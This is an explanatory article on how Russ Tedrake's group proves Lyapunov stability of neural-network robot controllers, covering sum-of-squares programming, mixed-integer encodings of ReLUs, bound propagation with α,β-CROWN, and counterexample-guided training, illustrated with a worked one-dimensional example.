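# Russ Tedrake's group on verifying and certifying neural-network controllers

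## What does it mean to prove that a controller is stable?

A controller is a function that takes a robot's state, such as its joint angles and velocities, or sensor measurements of it, and returns a command such as a motor torque. Engineers call a controller stable if the robot settles at a chosen goal state and returns there after a disturbance. Many controllers are now neural networks, and engineers usually judge them by simulating the robot from various starting states and checking whether it reaches the goal. Simulation can test only a finite number of starting states, while a proof of stability covers every state in a region. Russ Tedrake, a professor at MIT, has worked on such proofs since at least 2009, first for simple controllers and later for neural networks. His coauthors include Hongkai Dai of the Toyota Research Institute, Lujie Yang of MIT and Benoit Landry of Stanford. Tedrake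 was also a senior vice president at the Toyota Research Institute and has since started a company (The Robot Report, *Russ Tedrake to unveil stealth AI startup at Robotics Summit*, 2026).

### The Lyapunov conditions

We can show where a swinging pendulum with friction ends up, even though no practical formula gives its angle at a given time. Friction drains the pendulum's energy whenever it moves, and that energy is lowest when the pendulum hangs at rest. Tedrake (2024) introduces stability proofs with this example in *Underactuated Robotics*, the notes for his MIT course. A Lyapunov function, from the theory Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, generalises the energy. It is any function V of the state that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreasing as the system moves. It need not correspond to a physical quantity.

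The pendulum's energy is slightly awkward as a Lyapunov function because it momentarily stops falling at the end of each swing, when the velocity is zero. Tedrake needs an extra argument to complete the proof. The group's work on neural networks avoids this problem by requiring the Lyapunov function V to fall by a fixed fraction at every step.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, write the system in discrete time. If the state at step t is x_t and the command is u_t, the next state is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where f is the model of the robot and u_t must respect the limits of the motors. The goal x* is an equilibrium, meaning that some command u* keeps the system there. Once a controller supplies the command, the next state depends on the current state alone. V is then a Lyapunov function on a set S of states if

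- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,
- V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x_t) for every x_t in S.

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, is the decrease rate. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used the same conditions three years earlier.

Each of these conditions covers at most one time step, but together they determine what happens over all time if S is the set of states where V is below some threshold ρ. For any state in S, the decrease condition keeps the next value of V below ρ, so the next state is also in S. A set with this property is called invariant. The decrease condition therefore applies at every step, and after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. This bound tends to zero, so for a continuous V on a bounded region the state must tend to the goal.

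Verifiers for neural networks search over a bounded box of states, the region of interest B. If the box cuts off part of the set where V is below ρ, the proof must also show that no state in S can leave B in a single step.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the goal. It depends only on the robot model and the controller. The certified region S is the part of it that the proof covers, so the system may also converge from states outside S. The size of S also depends on the choice of V, on κ and on how good the verifier is.

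### A one-dimensional example

A simple example is a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is 1.2x + u, where u is the control input. The goal is x = 0, but without control (u = 0), x grows by 20% each step. The controller is u = −0.7x, clamped to the interval from −1 to 1 by the motor's limits. Let V = |x| and κ = 0.1.

When |x| is at most 10/7 (about 1.43), the clamp has no effect. The next state is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so V halves, which is much more than the required 10% fall. Beyond 10/7, the motor saturates and pushes towards zero with a constant force of 1, so the new |x| is 1.2|x| − 1.

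This is smaller than |x| exactly when |x| < 5. At 5 the system stands still, and beyond 5 it diverges, so the true region of attraction is |x| < 5. The decrease condition is stricter and requires 1.2|x| − 1 ≤ 0.9|x|, which holds only up to |x| = 10/3. With this V and this κ, the largest ρ is therefore 10/3, and the certified region leaves out a third of the region of attraction. From x = 4, for example, the next state is 3.8, which is closer to the goal, but V has fallen by only 5% instead of the required 10%.

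A smaller κ recovers most of the lost region. For κ up to 0.5, the certified region extends to 1/(0.2 + κ), which is about 4.76 for κ = 0.01 and approaches 5 as κ goes to zero. The guaranteed convergence rate is slower with a smaller κ, but the guarantee is loose anyway. From x = 3, the condition with κ = 0.1 guarantees that |x| is below 0.01 after 55 steps, and the system gets there in 11.

Simulation works poorly near the edge. After ten steps, a run that starts at 4.99 is at about 4.94, and one that starts at 5.01 is at about 5.06. The two runs look nearly the same, but the first ends at the goal and the second diverges.

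This controller is already a small neural network. The standard unit in the networks the group studied is the ReLU, which computes max(y, 0). Two ReLUs make a clamp, ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y − 1) − 1, which equals y between −1 and 1 and the nearer limit outside that range. V is a network too, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The proof above checked each straight piece of these functions separately, which is easy with one state and two kinks. The difficulty in everything that follows is doing the equivalent for a robot with a dozen states and a network with many units.

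### What the group could certify before neural networks

The Lyapunov conditions are hard to check because they must hold for every state x. Tedrake acknowledges in his notes that checking V at many sample points does work, and that smoothness assumptions might extend the result to the points in between. But a grid with ten values for each of 12 state variables has a trillion points. For years the group's main alternative was sum-of-squares (SOS) programming, which applies when all the functions involved are polynomials.

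A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² is (x − y)² + y². *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (Dai and Permenter, 2022) gives the general test. A polynomial p of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when p(x) = m(x)ᵀ S m(x) for some positive semidefinite matrix S (not the set of states here), where m(x) lists the monomials up to degree d. Positive semidefinite means that vᵀSv is never negative for any vector v. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of S. Since positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, searching for S is a convex problem called a semidefinite program, and a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global.

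Most of this work is in continuous time, where the decrease condition becomes V̇ < 0, with V̇ the rate of change of V along the motion. The condition only has to hold where V ≤ ρ, and SOS programming handles that restriction with a multiplier. The solver looks for a polynomial λ, itself a sum of squares, such that

−V̇ + λ(V − ρ) is a sum of squares.

Inside the region, V − ρ is zero or negative, so the second term cannot increase the total. If the total is non-negative, −V̇ must be non-negative too.

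One of Tedrake's examples can be worked by hand. The system ẋ = −x + x³ has the region of attraction −1 < x < 1. With V = x², −V̇ is 2x² − 2x⁴, and the multiplier λ = 2x² turns the expression above into 2(1 − ρ)x². For every ρ below 1, this is a sum of squares and strictly positive away from the goal, which completes the proof. No multiplier works for ρ above 1, because V increases just beyond x = 1. In practice, the solver finds λ, and a line search raises ρ until the solver fails.

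When the solver fails on a harder system, the method may be the cause. Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, and some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. Tedrake has still found the approach "surprisingly effective in practice", and his explanation is that a system with one Lyapunov function usually has many others close to it.

In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) applied the method to the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller that engineers compute from a linearised model. LQR comes with a quadratic cost function, which serves as V, leaving only ρ and the multiplier to find. The verified region around the goal is often small, so the algorithm plans trajectories that lead into it, stabilises each with its own LQR controller, verifies a "funnel" of states around each one, and grows a tree of funnels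 backwards from the goal. Where the dynamics were not polynomial, Tedrake and colleagues used a Taylor expansion without bounding its error, so the certificate in those cases strictly applies to the approximation.

Searching for the controller as well gives larger regions, but the problem is then no longer convex, because the unknown coefficients of V, of the controller and of the multiplier multiply one another. Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake (2012), in *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming*, alternated: hold V fixed and improve the rest, then hold the rest fixed and improve V. They tried this on the Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the elbow, whose drive slips above 5 newton-metres. The search took 39 rounds of about two minutes each. The set of starting states that it certified for the swing-up strictly contained the set for LQR. (The check covered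 all states at 105 sampled moments of the swing, rather than at every moment.)

The real Acrobot then swung up and balanced in all 30 trials, but some trajectories left the verified funnel towards the end. The theorem rules this out for the model, and it didn't happen in any of 100 simulated runs. Majumdar and colleagues attributed the exits to errors in the state estimate and in the model, particularly the slipping drive.

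Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares*, avoided the Taylor expansion by replacing the angle θ with the variables sin θ and cos θ, constrained so that their squares add up to 1. This makes the equations of a pendulum exactly polynomial. Their Lyapunov functions were upper bounds on the cost of reaching the goal, and these bounds must fall as the robot incurs that cost. A quadratic bound took 0.3 seconds to compute for a pendulum, 6.4 seconds for a cart-pole (a pole hinged on a moving cart) and 1,100 seconds for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. A related method, with a lower bound of degree six, produced what they believe is the first SOS-based controller to swing up a cart-pole without following a planned trajectory. For the quadrotor, they verified the inequalities for velocities up to 1 in each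 direction. They also report recovery from velocities of 8, far outside the range the proof covers.

In Dai and Permenter's quadrotor experiment, more expressive controllers took far more computation to find. For a given V, finding a linear controller took 11 seconds and a cubic one 1,540 seconds, and the search for a controller of degree five ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes. Their own method proves, without specifying a controller, that at every state in the region some permissible command makes V fall fast enough. A small optimisation then picks such a command while the robot flies. Each SOS program took about 615 seconds, and the certified region included a state with the quadrotor five metres off along each of two axes and rolled by 140 degrees.

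That does not help someone who already has a neural network and wants to know whether it is stable. A ReLU is not a polynomial, because it has a kink. Majumdar and colleagues handled the kinks in a clamped command by writing separate conditions for when the command is at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or in between. With m motors there are 3^m combinations, or 81 for a quadrotor's four rotors. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to about a million combinations of active and inactive units.

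SOS programming can avoid the cases, because w = max(y, 0) holds exactly when w ≥ 0, w ≥ y and w(w − y) = 0, and it accepts constraints of that form. But every unit then adds a variable, and the matrix S has a row for each monomial. With monomials up to degree two, S has 105 rows for 13 variables and 595 rows for 33. Discrete time makes the problem harder, because V must be evaluated at the next state, which multiplies the degrees of the polynomials, while computing V̇ only adds them.

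Sensor readings cause similar trouble. A range finder that returns its maximum for anything out of range is another clamp, and the proof must also cover the observer, the component that estimates the state from the readings. SOS programming can handle some such systems. In *Synthesizing Stable Reduced-Order Visuomotor Policies for Nonlinear Systems via Sums-of-Squares Optimization*, Chou and Tedrake (2023) designed polynomial controllers that act on camera images through a learned perception module, with a guarantee of stability. For ReLU controllers, which are not polynomial, Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which takes advantage of the network being linear between its kinks.

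## How does mixed-integer programming check a ReLU controller?

One way to check the decrease condition is to look for the state in the box B where it fails by the most. The violation at a state x_t is V(x_{t+1}) − (1 − κ)V(x_t). Because B contains the goal, where the violation is zero, the condition holds throughout B exactly when the largest violation is zero. If the controller, V and the robot model are all ReLU networks, the violation is piecewise linear in the state. Maximising it is then a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A MIP solver is a complete verifier, meaning that given enough time it returns either a proof or a counterexample.

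### One ReLU, one binary variable

Take a single unit w = max(y, 0) and suppose that its input y always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

- w ≥ 0 and w ≥ y,
- w ≤ u·a,
- w ≤ y − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the second line forces w to 0, and w ≥ y then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. If a = 1, the third line becomes w ≤ y, so w equals y, which cannot be negative. The binary variable a records whether the unit is on or off, and the remaining constraints are linear in both cases. A leaky ReLU needs only slightly different coefficients.

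A unit needs a binary variable only if its bounds l and u lie on both sides of zero, because it could then be either on or off. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and w = y, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off and w = 0.

If a may instead take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow every pair (y, w) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex relaxation of the ReLU, the smallest convex set that contains the unit's whole graph. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which is fast to solve. It allows all the true input-output pairs and some false ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so doubling both bounds quadruples it.

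A MIP solver starts from this relaxation. If the upper bound is too high to settle the question, the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and relaxes the rest. It discards any subproblem whose upper bound is no better than a solution it already has. Solvers also add linear constraints, called cuts, that remove false solutions. The whole procedure is called branch-and-cut.

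### The check on the one-dimensional example

In the earlier example, the next state is 1.2x + u, the controller clamps −0.7x to [−1, 1], V = |x| and κ = 0.1. The MIP needs two binary variables for the clamp and one each for |x_t| and |x_{t+1}|, so there are 16 combinations of binary values.

On B = [−4, 4], the worst violation is 0.2, at x = 4 and x = −4, where V falls too slowly. The solver returns one of these states as a counterexample. This rules out this V with this κ, but the controller may still be stable, since the system does converge from that state. On B = [−3, 3], the worst violation is zero, at the goal, so the check passes.

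The relaxation alone would not have shown this, because on [−3, 3] it gives a maximum violation of 2.6 even with the tightest possible bounds on every unit. Splitting the box at x = 0 is enough. When x is between 0 and 3, the controller never pushes in the positive direction, which decides one of the clamp's ReLUs, and the next state cannot be negative. Relaxing the one ReLU left undecided limits the next state to about 0.867x, below the 0.9x that the condition allows. The other half is the mirror image, so two linear programs are enough to check all 16 combinations, provided the solver recomputes the bounds after the split.

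### Image classifiers with 100,000 ReLUs

Tedrake's group first applied this encoding to image classifiers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) asked whether changing each pixel by at most ε could make a network mislabel an image. They answered this for one network with 4,804 ReLUs on every test image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The network mislabeled 4.38% of the images, either as given or after some allowed change. The solver proved that no allowed change could make it mislabel the rest. A standard gradient-based attack had found errors for 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82%.

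Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any network a complete verifier had handled before. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. Image verification benchmarks have since grown to include a classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

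These MIPs were tractable because the bounds decided most of the units. In the 4,804-ReLU network, an average of 121 units per image remained undecided, and more than 95% of the images needed no branching. Tjeng and colleagues computed rough bounds with interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. They solved linear programs for tighter bounds only where a unit was still undecided. A second network with the same architecture but different training left 546 units undecided, and its mean time per image was 136 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first.

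The method's speed depends heavily on using the small input region to compute the bounds. In an ablation, Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds as if the input could be any valid image, and restricted it to the neighbourhood of the test image only afterwards. The mean time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of subproblems rose from about 2 to 650.

A stability proof must cover a whole box of states, often the full range of angles and speeds at which the robot operates, so a much larger share of the units can switch on or off than in a small region. In the one-dimensional example, both ReLUs in the clamp are decided if x stays between 0.5 and 0.6, and neither is decided on [−3, 3]. The kink in |x| is at the goal, so it is undecided in any box around the goal. A stability proof also needs a tighter bound. A loose upper bound is enough for a classifier when the correct label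 scores well above the others, as it often does. The largest Lyapunov violation is exactly zero even when the Lyapunov conditions hold, so the solver has to keep branching until its upper bound comes down to zero, or within numerical tolerance of it.

### From a given system to a learned controller

The group's first work on stability, after its work on classifiers, did not include a controller. In *Counter-example guided synthesis of neural network Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2020) took a piecewise linear system as given and trained a leaky-ReLU network as its Lyapunov function V. The training loss was the largest violation of the Lyapunov conditions, which they computed with a MIP. Earlier optimisation methods for piecewise linear Lyapunov functions needed the user to divide the state space into pieces in advance. In this method the network's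 kinks define the pieces, so training finds the division and the function together.

A year later, Dai and colleagues trained the controller as well. To their knowledge, they were the first to synthesise a neural-network controller together with a neural-network Lyapunov function that proves it stable. Their method uses three leaky-ReLU networks.

The first is a model of the robot. A quadrotor's equations of motion contain sines and products of variables, which a linear MIP cannot represent, so they simulated the equations from many states and commands and fitted a network φ_dyn to the results. The model is

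x_{t+1} = φ_dyn(x_t, u_t) − φ_dyn(x*, u*) + x*.

Subtracting the network's value at the goal makes the goal an exact equilibrium of the model, whatever the weights are. They treat the controller network φ_π the same way:

u_t = clamp(φ_π(x_t) − φ_π(x*) + u*),

where the clamp enforces the motor limits. The third network, φ_V, is part of the Lyapunov function:

V(x) = φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁.

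The last term is a 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*). It is needed because φ_V is piecewise linear and the goal will most likely lie inside one of its linear pieces. Near the goal, φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*) is then a tilted plane through zero, which is negative on one side. The 1-norm has a kink at the goal and rises in every direction, provided R has full column rank (no nonzero vector is mapped to zero), so a large enough R makes V positive around the goal. Training also adjusts R, in a form that guarantees full column rank.

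Two maximisations over B then check the Lyapunov conditions:

- the maximum of ε₁|R(x − x*)|₁ − V(x), which tests positivity,
- the maximum of V(x_{t+1}) − (1 − κ)V(x_t), which tests the decrease.

A MIP solver cannot handle the strict inequality V > 0, so Dai and colleagues instead require V ≥ ε₁|R(x − x*)|₁, where ε₁ is a constant between 0 and 1. They prove that this loses no generality, since any piecewise linear V that is positive away from the goal meets the new condition after rescaling. If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold on all of B. In practice they accept maxima of around 10⁻⁶, because the solver has limited numerical precision.

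### Two ways to train on counterexamples

When a check fails, the solver returns the worst counterexample and often others found while branching. Counterexample-guided training uses these states to adjust the networks, then runs the solver again. Dai and colleagues tried two versions of this training.

Algorithm 1 keeps a set of counterexamples for each condition. After every round, it adds new counterexamples and runs gradient descent on the total violation over these sets, changing the controller and V together. It stops when the solver finds no more violations.

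Algorithm 2 has no training set and reduces the maximum violation directly, which requires the derivative of a MIP's optimal value with respect to the network weights. After solving the MIP, the algorithm fixes the binary variables at their optimal values and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. These constraints form a linear system A s = b, where s collects the continuous variables, and the maximum is cᵀA⁻¹b + d. The entries of A, b, c and d are explicit functions of the weights, so backpropagation gives the gradient. The gradient is valid as long as a tiny change in the weights does not change which units are on or which constraints are active. The algorithm takes one gradient step, solves the MIPs again, and repeats.

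In the one-dimensional example, V can be |x| + c·max(|x| − 3, 0), a 1-norm plus a small ReLU network, with c starting at 0. On [−4, 4] the solver returns x = 4. The motor is saturated there, so the violation has zero gradient with respect to the controller's gain of 0.7. But the violation at that state is 0.2 − 0.1c, so gradient descent increases c. At c = 2 the worst violation on the whole box is zero, and the controller that failed with V = |x| passes with the same κ.

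Neither algorithm is certain to finish. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, also from 2020, describes a cutting-plane method that does guarantee termination. Each counterexample removes part of the set of candidate Lyapunov functions, and the next candidate comes from the centre of what is left. The method takes the controller as given and searches only for V.

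Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, verify a network that imitates a controller already known to be stable but slow to run, such as one that solves an optimisation problem at every time step. They use a MIP to compute the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. If the original controller tolerates disturbances of that size, the network is stable too. This method avoids the training loop, but it requires a stable controller to imitate, which Dai and colleagues did not need.

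### Choosing the certified region

A trajectory that starts in B may leave the box, so a successful check on B does not mean that every state in B converges. Dai and colleagues therefore compute the smallest value of V on the boundary of B and use it as ρ. Computing this minimum is another MIP, with one extra binary variable for each face of the box. In the one-dimensional example, B = [−3, 3] with V = |x| gives ρ = 3. B = [−4, 4] with the trained V gives ρ = 6, which certifies every state strictly between −4 and 4.

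In 2024, Yang and colleagues, including Dai and Tedrake, pointed out a gap in this argument. The check constrains V only inside B. In discrete time, a state near the edge of B could jump to a point outside B where V is also below ρ, and nothing is known about what happens next. (The one-dimensional example is safe because its V keeps rising outside the box.) The procedure is also wasteful because it requires V to fall on all of B, including corners outside the certified region.

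### What the 2021 method achieved

Dai and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that must balance upright, a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane (2D) and a full quadrotor (3D). The networks were tiny by machine-learning standards. The table's last column gives the number of ReLUs in the decrease check, where V appears twice, once for the current state and once for the next. That number excludes the clamps and 1-norms, which add more binary variables.

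| System | State variables | Hidden units: model | Hidden units: controller | Hidden units: V | ReLUs in the decrease check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 + 5 | 2 + 2 | 8 + 4 + 4 | 46 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 7 + 7 | 6 + 4 | 10 + 10 + 4 | 72 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10 + 10 | 16 + 8 | 16 + 12 + 8 | 116 |

The MIP for the 3D quadrotor can therefore have about as many undecided units as the one for the MNIST classifier, which has 4,804 units in total. The classifier needed one proof per image, whereas training a controller requires solving new MIPs after every update.

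For the pendulum, they began with a small box around the upright position and enlarged it in stages, starting each stage from the previous networks. Training took a few minutes on the small box and up to 3 hours on a box covering every angle and speeds up to 5 radians per second. Training for the 2D quadrotor took 20 minutes on a small box and a day on a large one, with tilts of up to 90 degrees. Training the 3D quadrotor's controller took 3 days.

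Dai and colleagues compared the two algorithms on fairly small boxes. For the pendulum, Algorithm 1 took 8.4 seconds on average and Algorithm 2 took 224. For the 2D quadrotor, they took about the same time, 948 and 1,005 seconds, although the first average leaves out two runs that hit a six-hour limit. For the 3D quadrotor, Algorithm 1 had not finished after 5 days, while Algorithm 2 took 66 hours. Dai and colleagues suspect that Algorithm 1 overfits, because a few counterexamples represent a two-dimensional state space well, but in twelve dimensions, removing the violations at those states creates large ones elsewhere. The loss curves for the 2D quadrotor fit this explanation, since they fluctuate wildly with Algorithm 1 and fall steadily with Algorithm 2. The 3D comparison used only three runs, and they call the result inconclusive.

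They also simulated the 2D quadrotor from 10,000 random starting states, with the trained controller and with an LQR controller, using the original equations of motion instead of the fitted network. Both controllers reached the goal from 8,078 states. The network alone succeeded from another 1,918, LQR alone from none, and both failed from 4. Much of this large advantage seems to come from the motor limits, which the network's training accounts for and LQR's design does not. With stronger motors, LQR could stabilise many of the states it lost. The starting states came from a box somewhat larger than the verified one, so the 1,918 is not a count of certified states. For the 3D quadrotor, the fitted model was less accurate, and V sometimes rose in simulations with the original equations.

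### The bottleneck

Dai and colleagues say the method's biggest problem is scalability, and that solving the MIPs is the slow part. The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of units, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. In practice, branch-and-cut discards most of the combinations, as it did in the one-dimensional example. Still, scalability limited what they could certify, since a more accurate model of the 3D quadrotor would have needed a network too large for the solver.

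Branch-and-cut takes exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that every algorithm must. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking whether a ReLU network is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else in a region is co-NP-complete. They prove the same for the decrease condition in continuous time. A single state that violates the condition is enough to refute a false claim, but a method that always settled the question in polynomial time would imply P = NP. Whether P equals NP is still open, and even if they differ, the best possible algorithm's running time might grow more slowly than exponentially.

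Better bounds help regardless of the worst case, because they fix more units as active or inactive before the search begins and let the solver discard more branches during it. This is why MIP is still used. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes bounds with its own fast method and, for smaller networks, passes them to a MIP solver. The competition now includes 80 Lyapunov checks on a small ReLU network with six inputs, and allows each tool about 27 seconds per check.

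## How did the 2024 method certify controllers that rely on sensor readings?

A robot's controller rarely has direct access to the robot's state. A drone might use a laser range finder (lidar) to measure distances to the ground, and software called an observer must estimate its height, tilt and speeds from those readings. A stability proof for such a robot has to cover the sensor, the observer and the controller together. In 2024, Yang and colleagues gave such proofs for neural-network controllers and observers, to their knowledge for the first time. Chou and Tedrake's guarantee a year earlier was for polynomial controllers. Yang and colleagues used a weaker condition than the 2021 method did and a faster verifier, both of which also help when the controller has the full state.

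### A condition for the certified region only

The 2021 method required V to fall at every state in the box B, and only then chose the certified region inside it. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, did the same with a different MIP. A single bad state in a corner of B makes such a check fail, even if that corner would never have been part of the certified region. Yang and colleagues instead require every state x_t in B to satisfy at least one of two alternatives:

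- V(x_t) ≥ ρ,
- V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x_t), and x_{t+1} is in B.

The certified region S now consists of the states in B where V is below ρ. The first alternative is false for every state in S, so the second must hold, which means that V falls and the next state is still in B. S is therefore invariant, and the state tends to the goal.

Requiring the next state to be in B closes the gap in the 2021 argument, where a state could jump out of the box. Wu and colleagues had closed it differently, by taking ρ from the minimum of V over a shell around the box, wide enough to contain every state the system could jump to.

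SOS programming already used the multiplier λ to restrict the decrease condition to the region where V ≤ ρ. Neural-network verifiers usually check a condition over a box, so the 2024 method expresses the same restriction with an "or", requiring that each state in the box either has V > ρ or satisfies the decrease condition.

In the one-dimensional example, with B = [−4, 4], V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the old check failed because V falls by only 5% at x = 4. The new check passes with ρ = 10/3, without any change to V or the controller. The state x = 4 satisfies the first alternative, and every state with |x| < 10/3 satisfies the second, because V falls by at least 10% and the next state is between −3 and 3. The old check could have certified the same interval only if the user had already chosen B = [−10/3, 10/3].

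In higher dimensions, the new condition can also certify a larger region for the same B. Yang and colleagues give the example of a point in the plane with next state x_t + 0.1u_t and controller u_t = −x_t, so each step moves the point 10% closer to the goal. Let V be the squared distance to the goal, κ = 0.1, and B the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. V falls by 19% per step everywhere. The smallest value of V on the square's boundary is 1, so the old procedure certifies the disc of radius 1, of area π. The new condition certifies the whole square, of area 4, for any ρ above 2.

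That is a gain of 27%, and it grows quickly with the number of state variables. With six, the certified region would be a cube of volume 64 under the new condition and a ball of volume 5.2 under the old one.

### Linear bounds on one ReLU

The verifier in the 2024 work is α,β-CROWN, which starts from linear bound propagation. It encloses each ReLU w = max(y, 0) between two straight lines. If y lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the bounds are

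αy ≤ w ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe this and the verifier's other steps. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that a MIP solver uses as its relaxation.

For x between 0 and 3, the next state in the one-dimensional example is 1.2x − 1 + w, where w = max(y, 0) and y = 1 − 0.7x. Since y ranges from −1.1 to 1, the upper line is w ≤ (y + 1.1)/2.1. Substituting for y gives w ≤ 1 − x/3, so the next state is at most about 0.867x. The MIP relaxation gave the same bound, which is below the 0.9x that the decrease condition allows.

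The check also needs a lower bound on the next state, because V is the absolute value of the state. With α = 1, w ≥ 1 − 0.7x, so the next state is at least 0.5x and therefore cannot be negative, and the decrease condition holds for every x from 0 to 3. With α = 0, the lower bound is 1.2x − 1, which is negative near the goal and too loose to finish the proof. The verifier can tune slopes such as α to tighten its bounds.

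With many layers, the calculation runs backwards from the output. It starts by writing the quantity to be bounded as a linear function of the last layer's units. It then replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, and substitutes the linear formula for the unit's input. Repeating this for each layer leaves a linear function of the state. The signs of that function's coefficients determine which corner of a box gives its largest value. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

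Interval arithmetic, which Tjeng and colleagues used for rough bounds, also takes little computation, but it treats 1.2x and w as unrelated, although both depend on x. For x between 0 and 3, it puts the next state between −1 and 3.6, while the linear bounds put it between 0 and 2.6.

Linear bounds also exist for sines, products and many other functions. Yang and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to all the operations in their robot models, so they could check the equations of motion instead of checking a network fitted to them, as in 2021.

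### Splitting the box and searching for ρ

The linear bounds are usually too loose over a large box, so the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It cuts the box in two, bounds each part, drops the parts that pass and cuts the others again. In a smaller box, the bounds fit the functions more closely and more of the ReLUs are always on or always off. The verifier branches on the state itself, whereas a MIP solver branches on whether a unit is on or off. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

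In the one-dimensional example with ρ = 3.3, the verifier can first split B = [−4, 4] at the goal. The two halves are mirror images, so it is enough to follow [0, 4]:

- On [0, 4], the bound on the next state is 0.95x, which is too high.
- On [0, 2], the bound is 0.7x, so this box passes.
- On [2, 4], the ReLU is always off and the next state is exactly 1.2x − 1. V still falls too slowly near 4, so the verifier must split again.
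- [2, 3] passes because V falls fast enough, and [3.5, 4] passes because V is above ρ.
- The interval from 3 to 3.5 needs three more cuts.

Seven boxes cover [0, 4]. If ρ were exactly 10/3, the condition would still be true, but repeated halving would never prove it, because one box would always have 10/3 in its interior. That box would contain both states with V below ρ and states where V falls too slowly. In practice, the verifier therefore certifies a ρ slightly below the largest valid one.

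With several state variables, the verifier must also choose which one to split. A common rule multiplies the box's width along each variable by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the variable with the largest product. Yang and colleagues also favoured splits through the goal, where the violation is zero and the bounds have to be very tight.

Very close to the goal, V is so small that the verifier can run into numerical problems. Yang and colleagues' released code therefore skips a tiny box around the goal, by default 0.1%, so the computation proves only that the system reaches this box. Wu and colleagues also left out a box around the goal. They proved that the system then reaches the box in finite time and stays near the goal afterwards, as long as the box is small enough and the functions involved do not change too steeply.

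The method uses bisection to find the largest ρ that meets the condition. If the condition holds for one ρ, it also holds for every smaller one, because more states then satisfy V ≥ ρ. The search starts with an estimate of ρ from training and scales it up or down until it has one value that passes and one that fails. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the two. In a pendulum example on the code page for Yang and colleagues' work, the search began at 603.5 and ended with 708.06 verified and 708.13 not verified.

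### Training with a cheap search

Yang and colleagues replaced the MIPs that the 2021 method solved throughout training with projected gradient descent, the kind of search that attackers use against image classifiers. It starts from many random states in B, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and returns any that leave the box to its edge. The search can miss counterexamples, but it is fast on a graphics processor.

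The violation now has to reflect both alternatives. At a state x_t it is the positive part of

min( ReLU(V(x_{t+1}) − (1 − κ)V(x_t)) + c₀H(x_{t+1}), ρ − V(x_t) ),

where H measures how far the next state is outside B and c₀ is a positive weight. The expression is positive exactly when both alternatives fail. Training collects the counterexamples and changes the controller and V, and the observer if there is one, to reduce the total violation.

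The method does not need to check separately that V is positive. V is either a network, |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*)| + |(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)|₁, or a quadratic function, (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*). Here ε is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix and training adjusts R. The matrix εI + RᵀR is positive definite for any R, so both forms are zero at the goal x* and positive everywhere else.

Reducing the violation alone could give a useless result, because the condition holds trivially if V is above ρ almost everywhere. The training loss therefore includes a term to enlarge the certified region. Yang and colleagues pick candidate states to certify and add a penalty if V exceeds ρ there. At first the candidates surround the goal on a level set of LQR's Lyapunov function. Later they can come from just outside the current region. During training, ρ is set above the smallest V that the search finds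 on the boundary of the box B, which lets the region spread to the edges of the box.

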